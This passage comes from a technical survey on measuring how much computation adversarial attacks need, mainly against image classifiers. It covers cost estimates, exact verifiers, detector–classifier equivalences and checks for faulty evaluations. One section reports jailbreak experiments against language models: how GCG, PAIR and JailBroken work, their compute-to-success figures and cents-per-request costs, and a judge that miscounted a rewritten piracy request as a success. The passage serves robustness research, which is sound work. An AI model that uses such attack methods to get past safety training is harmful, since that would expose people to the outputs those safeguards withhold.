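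The formula also leaves out the computation the attacker needs to train the substitute before the attack. On one GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, training took 1.2 hours for a decoder and 1.5 hours for a classifier, and the default attack took 3.5 hours. If the attack covered all 10,000 test pictures, it took about 1.3 seconds per picture.

### Forty thousand gradient evaluations in dollars

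*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger attack. The defence adds noise to copies of the picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 61.8% at 8/255. The paper's attack, a version of PGD with up to 400 steps and up to 100 draws per step, reduced it to 11.3%.

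At the maximum settings this is 40,000 gradient evaluations for a single picture. Turning that into dollars takes some assumptions:

- Every picture gets all 400 steps and all 100 draws, with no restarts.
- The network is a ResNet with 152 layers, which needs about 23 billion FLOPs for a forward pass on a picture of 224 × 224 pixels. CIFAR-10 pictures have 49 times fewer pixels, so this figure is probably much too high.
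- A gradient evaluation costs as much as three forward passes, or 69 billion FLOPs.
- The attacker rents an H100 and gets 100 trillion FLOPs per second out of it, about a tenth of its advertised peak for 16-bit arithmetic.
- The rent is $2.74 per hour, and the attacker pays only for the time used.

Multiplying 40,000 by 69 billion gives 2.76 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per picture. At the assumed speed, this takes 27.6 seconds and costs 2.1 cents. Zhang and colleagues tested 100 pictures, so one complete run would take about 46 minutes and cost $2.10. All 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures would take 77 hours on one GPU and cost $210.

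The assumptions could be wrong by a large factor without changing the conclusion much. A badly written program that ran ten times slower would take under five minutes and cost 21 cents per picture. If the amount of arithmetic fell in proportion to the number of pixels, the attack would take about half a second and cost less than a twentieth of a cent.

Converting steps to dollars in the same way shows that a defence can promise resistance up to a large number of steps and still give little protection. On this network, an attacker can exceed a limit of one million gradient evaluations per picture by spending just over 53 cents. At the same rental price, the month-long search in the opening puzzle would cost about $2,000.

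### Finding an attack and using it

In most attacks, the attacker first searches for an input that works and then sends it to the target. *AdversariaLLM* records queries, running time and FLOPs separately for each phase. This matters because attacks on language models can differ greatly in how much they do in each phase. Best-of-N does almost no searching and sends a great many slightly garbled versions of a request until the model answers one. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) searches at length for a string of characters to add to the request and then needs few attempts. An attacker whose account gets blocked after twenty refusals needs an attack that works in few attempts, and a single total would not show which attack does.

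For an ordinary image classifier, the second phase, submitting the altered picture, takes one forward pass. A randomised classifier may label the same picture correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, so the attacker may have to submit it several times. If the search costs F, each submission costs U, and a submission works with probability p, then one success costs F + U/p on average. For example, a picture that works a quarter of the time needs four submissions on average. The defender can raise U by charging for submissions, but cannot raise F this way. F matters less if one attack works on many targets.

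### Failed attempts, tuning and labour

The search fails on some pictures, and the passes used on those count too. The defence of Bakiskan and colleagues labels 80.06% of unaltered pictures correctly and 39.53% of attacked ones. So an attacker who tries only the pictures it labels correctly when unaltered succeeds on about half of them. At 800 passes per attempt, each adversarial example takes about 1,600 passes.

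The cost of an attack also includes tuning. Bakiskan and colleagues write that they experimented extensively and report only the most effective attacks, so the computation for the others is unreported. Zhang and colleagues report more of their intermediate results. Plain PGD with 500 steps reduced accuracy to 54.0%. Attacking a version of the model that combines predictions more simply, then transferring the results, reduced it to 32.6%. EoT lowered it to 27.5%, and more steps, more draws and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. The two-cent estimate covers only the last of these attacks. It also leaves out an earlier version that had to be corrected after one of the defence's inventors found a bug allowing changes ten times larger than the budget. Assuming a researcher costs $100 an hour, one week of such work costs $4,000, nearly two thousand times the $2.10 for the final run.

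Bugs can also make an attack seem to need more computation than it does. *AdversariaLLM* fixed errors in how existing tools convert text for the model, and GCG's success rate rose by up to 28% on some models, with the same algorithm and model weights. An evaluator using the older tools would have run more steps and attributed the extra computation to the model's robustness.

Nobody can reconstruct these costs afterwards without a log. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), which proposes a new defence, reports the computation used for training in FLOPs but excludes preliminary failed runs and the attacks used for testing. The defence's developers also did not systematically record the time spent on exploratory runs. Whether the omission matters depends on the attacker, because the first person to break a defence pays for all the failed ideas, while the second can download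 the code and pay two cents a picture.

### Measuring risk against computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues have made the most thorough attempt to measure attacks on a common scale of computation, but they study jailbreaks of language models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give answers its safety training taught it to refuse. An attacker may write any prompt, so there is no perturbation budget, and another model has to classify the answers as harmful or not. Their numbers therefore don't apply to image classifiers, though their method would.

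They start from a standard approximation. A forward pass costs about 2NL FLOPs, where N is the number of parameters in the model and L is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that it processes. They then add up the passes in one step of each of three attacks:

- JailBroken puts the request into a randomly chosen template, such as a role-play or an encoded message. A step costs one answer from the target model plus one reading by the judge.
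- PAIR has a second language model, with 7 billion parameters, rewrite the request after each refusal, which adds the cost of the rewriting.
- GCG adds an ending of 20 tokens to the request. Each step uses the gradient to pick promising replacements, tests 128 of them with a forward pass each, and keeps the best. Ehghaghi and colleagues charge the gradient as three more forward passes, so a step costs 131 × 2NL plus the answer and the judge.

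The risk-compute curve drawn from these FLOP counts has one point for each number of steps. It plots the risk, which is the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded so far, against the average FLOPs spent per request. Suppose an attack on four requests uses 10 trillion FLOPs (10 TFLOPs) per step on each request, and succeeds on the first request at step 1, on the second at step 2, on the third at step 4 and never on the fourth. After one step, the risk is 25% at an average of 10 TFLOPs. After two steps, it is 50% at 17.5 TFLOPs rather than 20, because the attacker stopped working on the first request once the attack succeeded. After four steps, it is 75% at 27.5 TFLOPs.

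The main summary number is the compute to 50% risk, which is 17.5 TFLOPs in the example. This is an average over all requests, including the failures. Only half the requests have succeeded at that point, so the attack has used 35 TFLOPs per success. Ehghaghi and colleagues also report an "average efficiency", which they define as the area under the curve divided by the largest average compute. That formula gives an average risk, but they report the results as risk per TFLOP, so the figures are hard to interpret.

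The experiment tested ten models on 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection, with ten repetitions. The table gives the compute needed to reach 50% risk, in TFLOPs, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets. The four Tulu 3 models come from different stages in the training of one model with 8 billion parameters.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, before safety training | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
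| Tulu 3, after training on example answers | ∞ (31%) | ∞ (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu 3, after training on preferences | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Tulu 3, final | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
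| Qwen3, 4 billion | ∞ (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, extra safety training | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

The first row best shows why computation should be measured. All three attacks succeed every time, so the success rates can't separate them, but GCG uses more than six times as much computation as JailBroken. The table also shows that a defence can make one attack need much more computation while another still needs little. GCG needs 20 times as much computation on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest, but JailBroken needs only 2.8 times as much, so an attacker would just use JailBroken. Extra safety training on Qwen3 somewhat increased the computation that PAIR and JailBroken needed but made GCG more successful, probably because that training used attacks in natural language and GCG produces strings that no person would write.

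The tenth model, a Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, stood in for a system whose parameters the attacker cannot see. Endings that GCG had found on another model worked on 15% of requests. The compute an attack needs also depends on the subject of the request. On the Qwen3 model with extra safety training, the compute JailBroken needed to reach 50% risk varied about fivefold between categories, with harassment needing the most and cybercrime the least. A second collection of 100 requests gave nearly the same rankings, although some of its requests come from the first.

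The attacks cost little in dollars. One GCG run over the 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on an L40S, a cheaper GPU than the H100. Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, lists the L40S at $0.97 per hour, so GCG cost 1.5 to 5 cents per request. The other two attacks took half an hour to an hour per run and cost less than half a cent per request.

### What "infinite" means after ten steps

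Ehghaghi and colleagues stopped every attack after ten steps and gave it a score of ∞ if it had not reached a 50% success rate by then. GCG had succeeded on 36% of requests against the ordinary Qwen3 model when it stopped, and nobody knows whether it would have passed 50% at step 15, at step 500 or never. JailBroken reached exactly 50% on the second Tulu 3 model and scored 52.4, but a few more refusals would have changed its score to ∞.

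Ten steps is very short for GCG, which replaces one token of its 20-token ending per step and so can change at most ten of them. *AdversariaLLM* describes 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidate prompts, an average of 250 per run. If each candidate is the result of one step, those runs were 25 times as long. Ehghaghi and colleagues write that the transferred endings fail to reach 50% "regardless of the attack budget". The curve flattens early, which gives this claim some support, but ten steps are too few to establish it. An entry of "more than" the amount of computation actually used would be more accurate than ∞.

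A GCG step takes up to 14 times as much computation on the 7-billion-parameter model as on the 0.5-billion one because the model is larger, which accounts for much of the 20-fold increase in the attack's computation. Some of the increase reflects real resistance, since the success rate after ten steps also fell from 99% on the smaller model to 73% on the larger one.

The judge distorts the totals in the other direction, because Ehghaghi and colleagues count its computation as part of the attack, although an attacker could read the answers instead. The judge has 8 billion parameters, so on the smallest target it accounts for nearly all of JailBroken's computation, and adding this fixed amount makes the models look more alike than they are. The totals also don't fit the text lengths they report. A judge of that size reading 1,800 tokens, the low end of their range, would need about 29 TFLOPs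 per step, but they report 8.2 TFLOPs for an entire attack. The measured GPU hours are a safer basis for a price than the FLOPs.

Finally, the judge sometimes counts a failed attack as a success. In one published example, PAIR starts with a request for help downloading from a piracy site without getting caught. By step 10, it has rewritten the request as a question about sharing open-source software efficiently, and the judge marks the answer as a success. An attacker who wanted the original information would have had to run the attack for longer.

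## Weighing computation against the size of the change

The amount of computation an attack needs should be judged together with the size of the change the attacker could make, called the perturbation budget ε. An attack that takes 40,000 gradient evaluations at ε = 8/255 might need only a few hundred at 16/255, and at 2/255 it might still fail after 40 million. Attack success therefore depends on both ε and the compute budget. The table below gives invented success rates for one attack on one classifier, counting only pictures that the classifier got right before the attack.

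| ε | 100 gradient evaluations | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 4/255 | 6% | 15% | 24% | 27% |
| 8/255 | 30% | 48% | 55% | 57% |
| 16/255 | 88% | 97% | 99% | 99% |

A claim about whether adversarial examples exist concerns the last column, which gives the true share of pictures that have one within ε. A claim about how much computation it takes to find them concerns one of the other columns, but it applies to every possible attack, and the table covers only one attack.

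The numbers never fall as you read to the right or downwards, because someone with a budget of eight levels can submit any picture that works with four, and extra computation can't undo a success. Real attack programs sometimes break this rule, for example because their steps grow with ε and overshoot. A success rate that drops when ε rises is a sign of a badly built attack and isn't evidence that the defence works. Looking for such drops doesn't catch every fault. A program that lets changes exceed ε, as an early version of Zhang and colleagues' attack did, can produce numbers that rise correctly but are all too high.

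In the table, reaching 24% takes a million evaluations at 4/255 and fewer than 100 at 8/255. Real attacks also usually need more evaluations at a smaller ε, because shrinking ε removes adversarial examples and never adds any. But if all the adversarial examples lie close to the original picture, a small ε can help by keeping the search near them.

### A slow attack with a tiny change, and a quick one with a larger change

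Suppose a defender claims that a picture has no adversarial example within 8/255, and that nobody could find one with fewer than a million gradient evaluations. One attack fools the classifier with a change of 2/255 after 50 million evaluations. Another needs only 500 evaluations but changes the picture by 12/255.

The slow attack refutes the existence claim, and would have done so at any perturbation limit of 2/255 or more, but the quick attack doesn't, because its change of 12 levels is larger than the threat model allows.

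Neither attack refutes the claim about computation, but the slow one should worry the defender. It used only two of the eight permitted levels of change, so its 50 million evaluations are an upper bound on what an attacker needs with all eight. The evaluator should run it again at the full ε before concluding anything about the computation required. If the new run takes 200,000 evaluations, the claim about computation is false as well.

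The quick attack may matter more to someone deciding whether to use the classifier, because a spammer has no reason to stop at eight levels if people can still read the advertisement at twelve.

### Two ways to use extra computation

PGD fixes ε in advance and looks for any adversarial example within it. Other attacks minimise distortion, which means that they look for the smallest change that fools the classifier. The Carlini–Wagner attack, one of the best known, minimises

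size of the change + c · max(margin, 0)

where c sets how much a correct answer counts against the attacker. Once the label is wrong, the second term is zero and the attack works only on shrinking the change.

A fixed-ε attack can stop working on a picture as soon as it succeeds, so extra computation goes to the pictures on which it has not yet succeeded. An attack that minimises distortion keeps working on every picture, and one run gives a success rate for every ε. Suppose the smallest successful changes it has found for five pictures are 2, 3, 5, 9 and 14 levels. The success rate is 40% at an ε of 4 levels, 60% at 8 and 100% at 16. If a longer run reduces the 9 to 7, the rate at 8 levels rises to 80% and the other two rates do not change.

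Reducing such a curve to one number can mislead. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022), Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues ranked attacks on a classifier of handwritten digits by the distortion they needed to bring accuracy below 1%. Two distortion-minimising attacks, DeepFool and FAB, lowered accuracy sharply with almost no distortion but never got it below 1%. The ranking therefore gave both an infinite score, although their curves looked better than nearly all the others.

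### Adding distance and time together

Sheatsley and colleagues also wanted to count time, since an attack that takes days is of little use against a system that works in real time. They define a combined budget:

B = distortion + θ · computing time

The weight θ represents how much the attacker cares about time. Ordinary evaluations use θ = 0, and at θ = 2 time counts twice as much as distortion.

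To see which attacks do best under this budget, they took eight known attacks apart and recombined the pieces. The pieces were four losses, three rules for choosing which numbers in the input to change, three distance measures and four optimisers. An attack could also start from a random point or not, and could use or omit a change of variables that keeps pixel values in range. That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, 568 of them new. They ran these on seven datasets, including CIFAR-10 and records of network traffic and malware, against both ordinary and adversarially trained models.

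They compared each attack with a hypothetical one that achieves, at every value of B, the lowest accuracy that any of the 576 achieved. No single attack matched it at every B. On handwritten digits, the effect of θ depended on the distance measure. For ℓ∞, the attacks that ranked well at θ = 0 also ranked well at θ = 2. For ℓ2, the ordinary straight-line distance, the ranking changed gradually as θ rose. For ℓ0, which counts how many numbers the attacker changes, giving time any weight reordered the ranking. Some attacks compute a separate gradient for every class, which takes a lot of time, and setting θ = 0 ignores that time.

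Adversarial training changed the ranking of attacks even more. Under ℓ2 with θ = 0, the ten best attacks on the ordinary digit classifier had a median rank of 445th out of 576 on the adversarially trained one. An evaluator who picks an attack because it works well on undefended models may therefore badly overestimate how hard it is to break a defended one.

The trouble with the combined budget is choosing θ, which Sheatsley and colleagues leave to the threat model. A value of θ can be interpreted only with a stated unit of time and machine. Suppose one attack changes a picture by 0.02 in 10 seconds, and another changes it by 0.05 in 1 second. They tie at θ = 0.0033 if time is in seconds and at θ = 0.2 if it is in minutes. On a GPU twice as fast, both values double.

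A sum also lets a fast enough attack get a low B with a change so large that the true class changes, which ε is meant to prevent. The formula makes sense for an attacker who trades computation against the size of the change, such as a spammer who pays for GPU time and loses readers as the picture gets uglier, because both losses are then in dollars. In most evaluations it is better to keep the two separate and report the computation needed at several values of ε.

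### Searching exhaustively

A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, either finds an adversarial example within ε or proves that none exists. Its results would fill in the last column of the table. There are far too many versions of the picture to check one by one, so verifiers use the structure of the network instead.

Most of the networks in question are built from ReLU units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z, and outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. From the permitted range of every pixel, the verifier works out the lowest value l and the highest value h that z can take. If l is at least 0, the unit always outputs z. If h is at most 0, it always outputs 0. Either way the unit is fixed, and the verifier can treat it as simple linear arithmetic. Otherwise the verifier adds a yes-or-no variable a, and describes the output y by four conditions:

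y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ h·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

With a = 1 these force y = z, and with a = 0 they force y = 0. If k units are not fixed, there are up to 2^k combinations of yes and no, and each is an ordinary linear problem. A good solver rules out most of them in large batches.

A smaller ε fixes more units. For example, in the picture with two pixels at 100 and 150, a unit that computes z as the first pixel minus the second plus 60 gets 10 before any change. With an ε of four levels, z lies between 2 and 18, so the unit is fixed. With an ε of eight levels, z lies between −6 and 26, so it can be negative or positive and the solver has to consider both cases.

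Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, built a verifier on these conditions and measured how much the restriction to a small region helps. On a digit classifier with 4,804 units at ε = 0.1 (about 25 levels), the verifier averaged 3.5 seconds per picture. When they calculated the ranges as if the attacker could submit any picture, the average rose to 58 seconds.

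They also found the exact robust accuracy of four networks of the same design, each trained for a different ε. The last column below is calculated from these results and counts only pictures that the network classified correctly before they were altered.

| ε in training and testing | Units not fixed | Time per picture | Accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Vulnerable pictures that PGD missed |
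|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 121 | 3.5 s | 95.89% | 95.62% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 116 | 7.3 s | 90.46% | 89.32% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 151 | 5.1 s | 77.30% | 74.21% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 173 | 5.1 s | 60.78% | 51.02% | 43% |

The times barely grow with ε because each network was trained for its own ε, and such training tends to fix units. The effect of ε is much clearer on a single network. When Tjeng and colleagues varied ε on the network trained for 0.1, the number of units they could not fix jumped when ε rose just above 0.102. Training method matters as much as size. An adversarially trained network of the same design had 546 unfixed units at ε = 0.1 and took 136 seconds per picture.

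PGD most often failed to find an adversarial example when the smallest change that fools the network was close to ε. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network to have many adversarial examples at distances just under ε, so that it looks robust under PGD but isn't.

On a given network, lowering ε makes gradient attacks harder and verification easier. When ε is small, a month of computation may therefore be better used on verification than on PGD.

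### What verifiers can handle now

Verifiers have improved a great deal. One standard test uses small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, with 300 units and five inputs. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In this year's verification competition, three tools settled all 186 cases, each within a limit of 116 seconds (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

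The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how many cases a verifier can settle. The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for that network, though some of them let only a single pixel change. On two networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, it settled 80% of 200 cases within 100 seconds each. On two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, it settled only 61.5%, even at a budget of 1/255. The organisers had removed the easiest cases from both of these tests.

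Ladner and colleagues also report how often α,β-CROWN ran out of time on four CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. At 2/255, it timed out on 6.6% of pictures for one network and 14.3% for a wider version. At 8/255, it timed out on 1.3% for both designs. Each network was trained for its own budget, so the lower rate at 8/255 doesn't show that a larger ε makes the search easier. The two trained for 8/255 got only about 57% of unaltered pictures right, against 84% and 85% for the other two, because their developers gave up accuracy to make verification easier.

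Another test in the competition contains adversarial examples that its designers hid from PGD. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them in 60 cases, while a deliberately simple tool that runs PGD and then tries a quick proof found none.

### How close ordinary attacks come to the exact minimum

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, compared the smallest change found by a pool of seven ordinary attacks with the exact minimum from Tjeng and colleagues' verifier. They used about 2,250 pictures each from CIFAR-10 and a collection of handwritten digits. With thorough settings, the pool's changes were on average 4.09% larger than the minimum on digits and 2.21% larger on CIFAR-10. With lighter settings, they were 4.65% and 2.04% larger, so the extra computation made almost no difference. The full experiment, including the exact solver, took about 45,000 core-hours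 on a cluster, while the lighter attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer.

An overshoot of 4% is compatible with PGD missing 43% of the vulnerable pictures if many of those pictures have true minimums just below the budget. With a budget of eight levels, a 4% overshoot causes a miss only when the true minimum is between about 7.7 and 8 levels. Many pictures may fall in that band on a network that its developers trained hard for exactly that budget, though few may on an ordinary network. Seven attacks together also miss fewer vulnerable pictures than PGD alone.

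Marro and Lombardi's result is encouraging, but it comes from tiny networks with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, the best of which classified only 56% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. They also left out the 12% to 16% of cases that the solver could not finish, which may well be the ones where ordinary attacks do worst. Nobody knows whether the overshoot stays this small on large defended networks.

### Cost and rarity

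If a fraction p of the permitted versions of a picture are adversarial, someone who tries versions at random needs 1/p tries on average. For the two-pixel picture, p can be counted exactly at each budget.

| Budget in levels | Permitted versions | Adversarial versions | Random tries on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,089 | 226 | 5 |
| 12 | 625 | 58 | 11 |
| 10 | 441 | 21 | 21 |
| 9 | 361 | 10 | 36 |
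| 8 | 289 | 3 | 96 |
| 7 | 225 | 0 | never succeeds |

The computation an attack needs grows faster and faster as ε approaches the smallest change that works, and below that size no amount of computation is enough. An attack that needs a huge amount of computation may do so only because its ε is close to this minimum.

Gradient attacks depend on a different fraction, q. Tjeng and colleagues explain that PGD succeeds from a random start exactly when the gradient leads from there to an adversarial example, and q is the share of starting points for which it does. On the two-pixel picture with a budget of eight levels, p is 1% and q is 69%, which is why PGD needs so few restarts. If the attack checks each starting point before it takes a step, q can't be smaller than p, so many failed restarts are evidence that p is small too. After 10,000 failures from independent starts, we can be 95% confident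 that p is below about 3 in 10,000, whereas a month of steps from one starting point gives us almost no evidence about p.

In images made up of thousands of numbers, p can be tiny even when a small change is enough. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier's margin falls by the same amount whenever any of the image's 3,072 numbers moves one level in the direction that hurts the classifier, and rises by that amount when the number moves the other way. An attacker moves every number in the direction that lowers the margin. Random noise moves about half of them the other way, so its typical effect is smaller by a factor of √3,072, or about 55. If the attacker needs only a tenth of the budget to fool this classifier, noise that randomly moves every number up or down by the full budget fools it only about once in 70 million tries.

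Whether a failure that rare matters without an attacker depends on how many pictures the system processes. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each filming 30 frames a second for two hours a day, produces about 22 billion frames a day. At one failure in 70 million, roughly 300 of those frames would be wrong. Most would do no harm, since the next frame arrives a thirtieth of a second later, but a system that acts on single pictures has no such protection. At p = 10⁻¹⁵, the fleet would average less than one wrong frame a century, so the failure would hardly matter unless somebody were searching for it.

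These calculations assume that real disturbances resemble independent noise on every pixel. Fog, glare and dirt on a lens don't resemble such noise, so the real failure rate could be far higher or lower than p.

### An exact exchange between computation and ε

The tables above show that computation and ε trade off at rates that differ from network to network. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves an exact rate for detectors, which are classifiers that may refuse to answer. A detector is robust at ε on a picture if it labels the unaltered picture correctly and, for every change within ε, either gives the right label or refuses.

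Tramèr shows how to turn any such detector into a classifier that always gives a label and is robust at ε/2. The classifier runs the detector on a picture that an attacker may have altered by up to ε/2, and uses the detector's label if there is one. Otherwise, it searches all versions within ε/2 of that picture for one that the detector labels, and uses that label.

The search always finds a picture that the detector labels, because the original is one and is within ε/2 of the altered picture. The label is also always right, because any picture the search finds is within ε/2 of the altered one and therefore within ε of the original, where the detector never gives a wrong label. Similarly, in coding theory, a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

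The search requires a very large amount of computation. For a detector robust at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it covers up to 9^3072 versions of an image, a number with more than 2,900 digits.

The exchange also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that refuses any picture with a differently labelled version within ε/2. If an attacker moves a picture by ε, the halfway point is within ε/2 of both the original and the altered picture. The classifier labels the halfway point correctly, so if it labels the altered picture wrongly, the two labels differ and the detector refuses the picture. The defence can therefore withstand twice the ε if it runs a search on every picture and is allowed to refuse.

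Tramèr uses the exchange to test whether published claims are plausible. One CIFAR-10 detector claimed 75% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9. If that were true, a slow classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45 would exist, but the best known classifier reached only 30%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied a classifier far better than any then known, and none of their inventors had mentioned this implication. Most had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of them.

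Tramèr concedes that a classifier with unlimited time might really be that good, but argues that a lack of data seems to limit classifiers more than a lack of computation. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, and falls short only on new ones. Certified defences, whose robust accuracy is proved, fit the exchange closely. The best certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and the best certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

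Marro and Lombardi propose a defence, Counter-Attack, that works like the reverse construction. It attacks every picture it receives and refuses to answer if the attack succeeds within ε. If the attack is exact, nobody can get a wrong label past the defence by changing a correctly labelled picture by ε or less, because the attack can always succeed by changing the picture back to the original. An ordinary attack is much faster but doesn't give this guarantee. Counter-Attack also refuses an unaltered picture if its attack finds an adversarial example within ε. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, an exact version would refuse at least 41% of unaltered pictures, because the model labels that share correctly until PGD alters them.

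## Checking whether a cheaper attack exists

An attack may need 40,000 gradient evaluations because adversarial examples are rare, because each pass through the defence is slow, or because the attack is badly built. Badly built attacks are so common that an evaluator should look for faults in the attack before crediting the defence for the computation required.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that had kept 60.15% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. The attack program had a bug that let the network keep updating the statistics it uses to rescale its internal values, so the network's behaviour changed from step to step. When Zimmermann and colleagues froze the statistics and raised the number of steps to 75, accuracy fell to 1% or less. Someone who kept the bug and only added steps could have used a month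 of GPU time and wrongly concluded that the defence made so much computation necessary.

### Running the attack for longer

Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to plot the attack's success rate against the number of steps for at least a few pictures. If the curve is still rising at the last step, the attack stopped too early. An attack usually needs more steps when the perturbation budget is larger or the step size is smaller. Plotting the loss for a single picture also helps, because a loss that jumps up and down may mean the steps are too large.

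Doubling the number of steps is a quick test for the same fault. Adversarial logit pairing is the classic example of a defence that failed against a longer search. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow used it in 2018 to train networks to give similar scores to a picture and its adversarial version. They reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against an attacker aiming for one specific wrong label. Later that year Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye ran PGD for many more steps, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

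A flat curve is weaker evidence than a rising one, because the search may be stuck, as it was on the two-pixel picture. Carlini and colleagues therefore also recommend restarting from random points, and mention that at least ten restarts have worked well. They add that an attack with many steps should never do worse than an attack with one. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, found a many-step attack doing worse than a one-step attack in the original tests of a defence with a reported accuracy of 51.02%. Their own attack lowered the accuracy to 3.7%.

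### Fixing the randomness and searching at random

If a defence makes random choices, the evaluator can draw one set of choices and use it in every pass. The attack then faces an ordinary classifier and ought to succeed. If it still fails, the randomness isn't the cause, and the attack probably has a fault. Once it succeeds, the evaluator gradually restores the randomness and tracks the fall in the success rate. Croce, Gowal and colleagues fixed the random choices of one defence and measured 56.4% accuracy, against 58.4% with fresh choices each time, so the randomness added about two percentage points.

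Random search doesn't use gradients, so a defence can't make it fail by distorting them. Carlini and colleagues suggest taking about a hundred pictures and trying a few hundred thousand random versions of each, starting far from the original and moving closer after each success. For one picture, 300,000 forward passes take about as much computation as 100,000 gradient evaluations. If random search finds an adversarial example that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack needs improving, but the evaluator learns little if it finds nothing, because random noise rarely fools a classifier.

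This check is more informative with a better black-box attack. One defence adjusts each picture to make the network more confident in its first answer. This flattens the loss, so attacks that rely on gradients or scores get little information, and the defence's inventors reported 79.2% accuracy. When Croce, Gowal and colleagues tested it with RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted labels, with 10,000 queries per picture, accuracy fell to 66.6%, the same as the network scored without the defence.

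### Attacking a simplified copy

Adversarial examples for one network often fool another, so an evaluator can remove the part of a defence that obstructs the search for them, attack the remaining model, and test the resulting images on the full defence. Carlini and colleagues recommend using a substitute model as similar to the defended one as possible, and images that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence, since these are more likely to fool the defended model.

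This check is easy to get wrong because AutoAttack, by default, returns a picture unaltered when it fails to fool the copy. If the copy is fairly robust, most of the pictures the evaluator submits to the full defence will therefore be clean. Croce, Gowal and colleagues show this with SODEF, a defence built on a network with 53.9% accuracy under attack. SODEF's accuracy was 60.9% on the pictures AutoAttack returned, an apparent gain of seven points. When they instead submitted the most damaging version of each picture, whether or not it had fooled the copy, accuracy fell to 52.2%, slightly worse than the network without SODEF.

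### Planting an adversarial example

A weakness of all these checks is that nobody knows whether there was an adversarial example to find. Zimmermann and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the classifier so that one certainly exists.

Most classifiers have many layers that turn a picture into features, and a final layer that turns the features into scores. The test replaces only the final layer. For each test picture, the evaluator generates random versions, some well inside the perturbation budget and others exactly at its edge. The evaluator then trains a new final layer to label the original and the inner versions A, and the versions at the edge B. If the new layer can't separate the two groups perfectly, the evaluator skips the picture. Otherwise, each version at the edge is an adversarial example, because it lies within the budget and has a different label from the original. The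 evaluator then runs the attack on this new classifier. If the attack finds no adversarial example, it is too weak.

Zimmermann and colleagues required an attack to succeed on at least 95% of pictures to pass the test. They applied it to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven failed. The original attack on the defence with the faulty statistics found an adversarial example for only 4% of pictures, while the corrected attack found one for all of them. Another defence, which tries to detect altered pictures, had a reported accuracy of 99%, but its inventors' attack had ignored the detector. An attack that took the detector into account reduced the accuracy to less than 12%.

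Neither a pass nor a failure is conclusive. One faulty evaluation passed because its attack worked, but the attack pushed inputs away from the classifier's own answer instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. Another passed because the planted examples were so easy that random search found them more than 75% of the time. Four improved attacks failed the test even though they had broken the real defences.

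The evaluator can make the test harder by moving the boundary between A and B closer to the planted examples. On one defence, Zimmermann and colleagues compared three attacks that had reduced its accuracy to 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As the test got harder, the two weaker attacks found fewer planted examples, while the strongest still found all of them. An evaluator could also record how much computation the attack uses on this test. If random search finds the planted example within 1,000 tries and a gradient attack needs 100,000 steps, then a large amount of computation on the real defence is probably due to the attack itself.

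### Random transformations

Some defences are designed to increase the computation each attack step needs. Random transformations add the least computation for the defender, since resizing a picture or adding noise takes almost none compared with a pass through the network. But the attacker needs expectation over transformation (EoT), which multiplies the computation in every step.

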